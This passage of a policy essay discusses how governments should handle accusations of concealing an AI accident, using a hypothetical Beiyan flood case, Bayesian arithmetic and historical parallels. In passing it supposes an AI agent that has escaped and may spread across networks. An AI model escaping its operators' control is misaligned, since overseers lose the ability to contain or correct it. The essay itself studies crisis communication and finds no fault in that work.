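A private question soon becomes public if officials talk to newspapers. The US protest over the Kara Sea event leaked in eight days. The channel will work better if the people at each end already know each other, so *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a habit of talking before a crisis.

The secretary of state could also have said on 9 March how confident the government was. "We think an AI accident is more likely than not" is easier to correct than a flat assertion, and the speaker loses less credibility if it is wrong. Such wording would probably protect China less than it protects the speaker. Early reports of weapons finds in Iraq were usually tentative, yet a third of the American students in the 2003 study remembered a discovery that never happened. Qualifications also disappear as a claim passes from analysts to ministers to headlines.

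Naming the true cause has the best experimental support. It also avoids much of the difficulty of proving that nothing happened, because a flood leaves physical traces. China could show reporters the damaged cooling plant without revealing anything about Beiyan's models. Suppose an innocent China could produce convincing evidence of a flood nine times in ten, and a guilty one could fake it two times in ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22, which lowers a 0.50 belief in the accusation to 0.18. That is a much better result than the weak inspection achieved, and it requires revealing far fewer secrets. The correction would also need to explain Beiyan's false statement about maintenance, or people will supply their own explanation.

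Explaining how American analysts misread the backup would probably do less for the public. Connor Desai and Reimers found no clear benefit from such explanations in the warehouse story. An explanation could still help foreign governments judge whether the same mistake was likely to happen again, and it would make it harder for the analysts to pretend they had been right.

A joint finding would combine several of these remedies. American and Chinese engineers could examine the cooling plant together and sign a short statement of the cause, without discussing the AI models. People in each country would then hear the conclusion from their own government, which many of them trust more than the rival's. According to EconoTimes, Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggests that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and a report on a flooded building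 would fit that description.

The certificate that ended the Yinhe search stopped neither the American theories about dumping nor the anger in China. A joint finding about Beiyan would be easier to dispute, since someone could accept that the pipe burst but argue that engineers burst it to shut down the agent.

### Whether caution would protect real cover-ups

Some accusations of concealment will be true, and a government that waits for proof may never make them. The argument for speaking early is stronger here than in the cases involving cucumbers or container ships, because evidence of an AI accident is easy to destroy. A late warning could also leave other countries exposed to an AI agent that had escaped.

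Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Let *p* be the probability that the accident happened, *B* the benefit of accusing a government that is hiding one, and *C* the cost of accusing an innocent government. Accusing is worthwhile on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is to say if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.2, so the secretary of state should accuse China even though she thinks it is probably innocent.

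But this compares an immediate accusation only with silence. She could also ask privately and go public a few days later if the answer is unsatisfactory. Suppose this would achieve three quarters of the benefit. An immediate accusation then adds only one unit of benefit instead of four, and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If the rogue agent could spread within hours, waiting would lose more of the benefit and the threshold would fall.

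False accusations can also help later cover-ups succeed. Arden's accusation raised a neutral viewer's belief from 20% to 50%, because she thought Arden four times as likely to make the charge if it was true as if it was false. A viewer who remembered the Beiyan affair might think Washington only twice as likely, and her belief would then rise from 20% to only 33%. A government that was hiding an accident would find it easier to persuade her that the Americans were wrong again.

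A warning about danger doesn't have to name a culprit. If American analysts had feared on 2 March that an agent was spreading, they could have told network operators around the world what the suspicious traffic looked like and how to block it. The operators would not have needed to know whether Beijing had hidden anything. In 2011 Germany issued a general warning about raw vegetables a day before Hamburg named the Spanish suppliers, and a court later ordered the city to pay compensation for naming them. An accusation of concealment can usually wait until somebody has asked the accused government what happened and given it a few days to answer.
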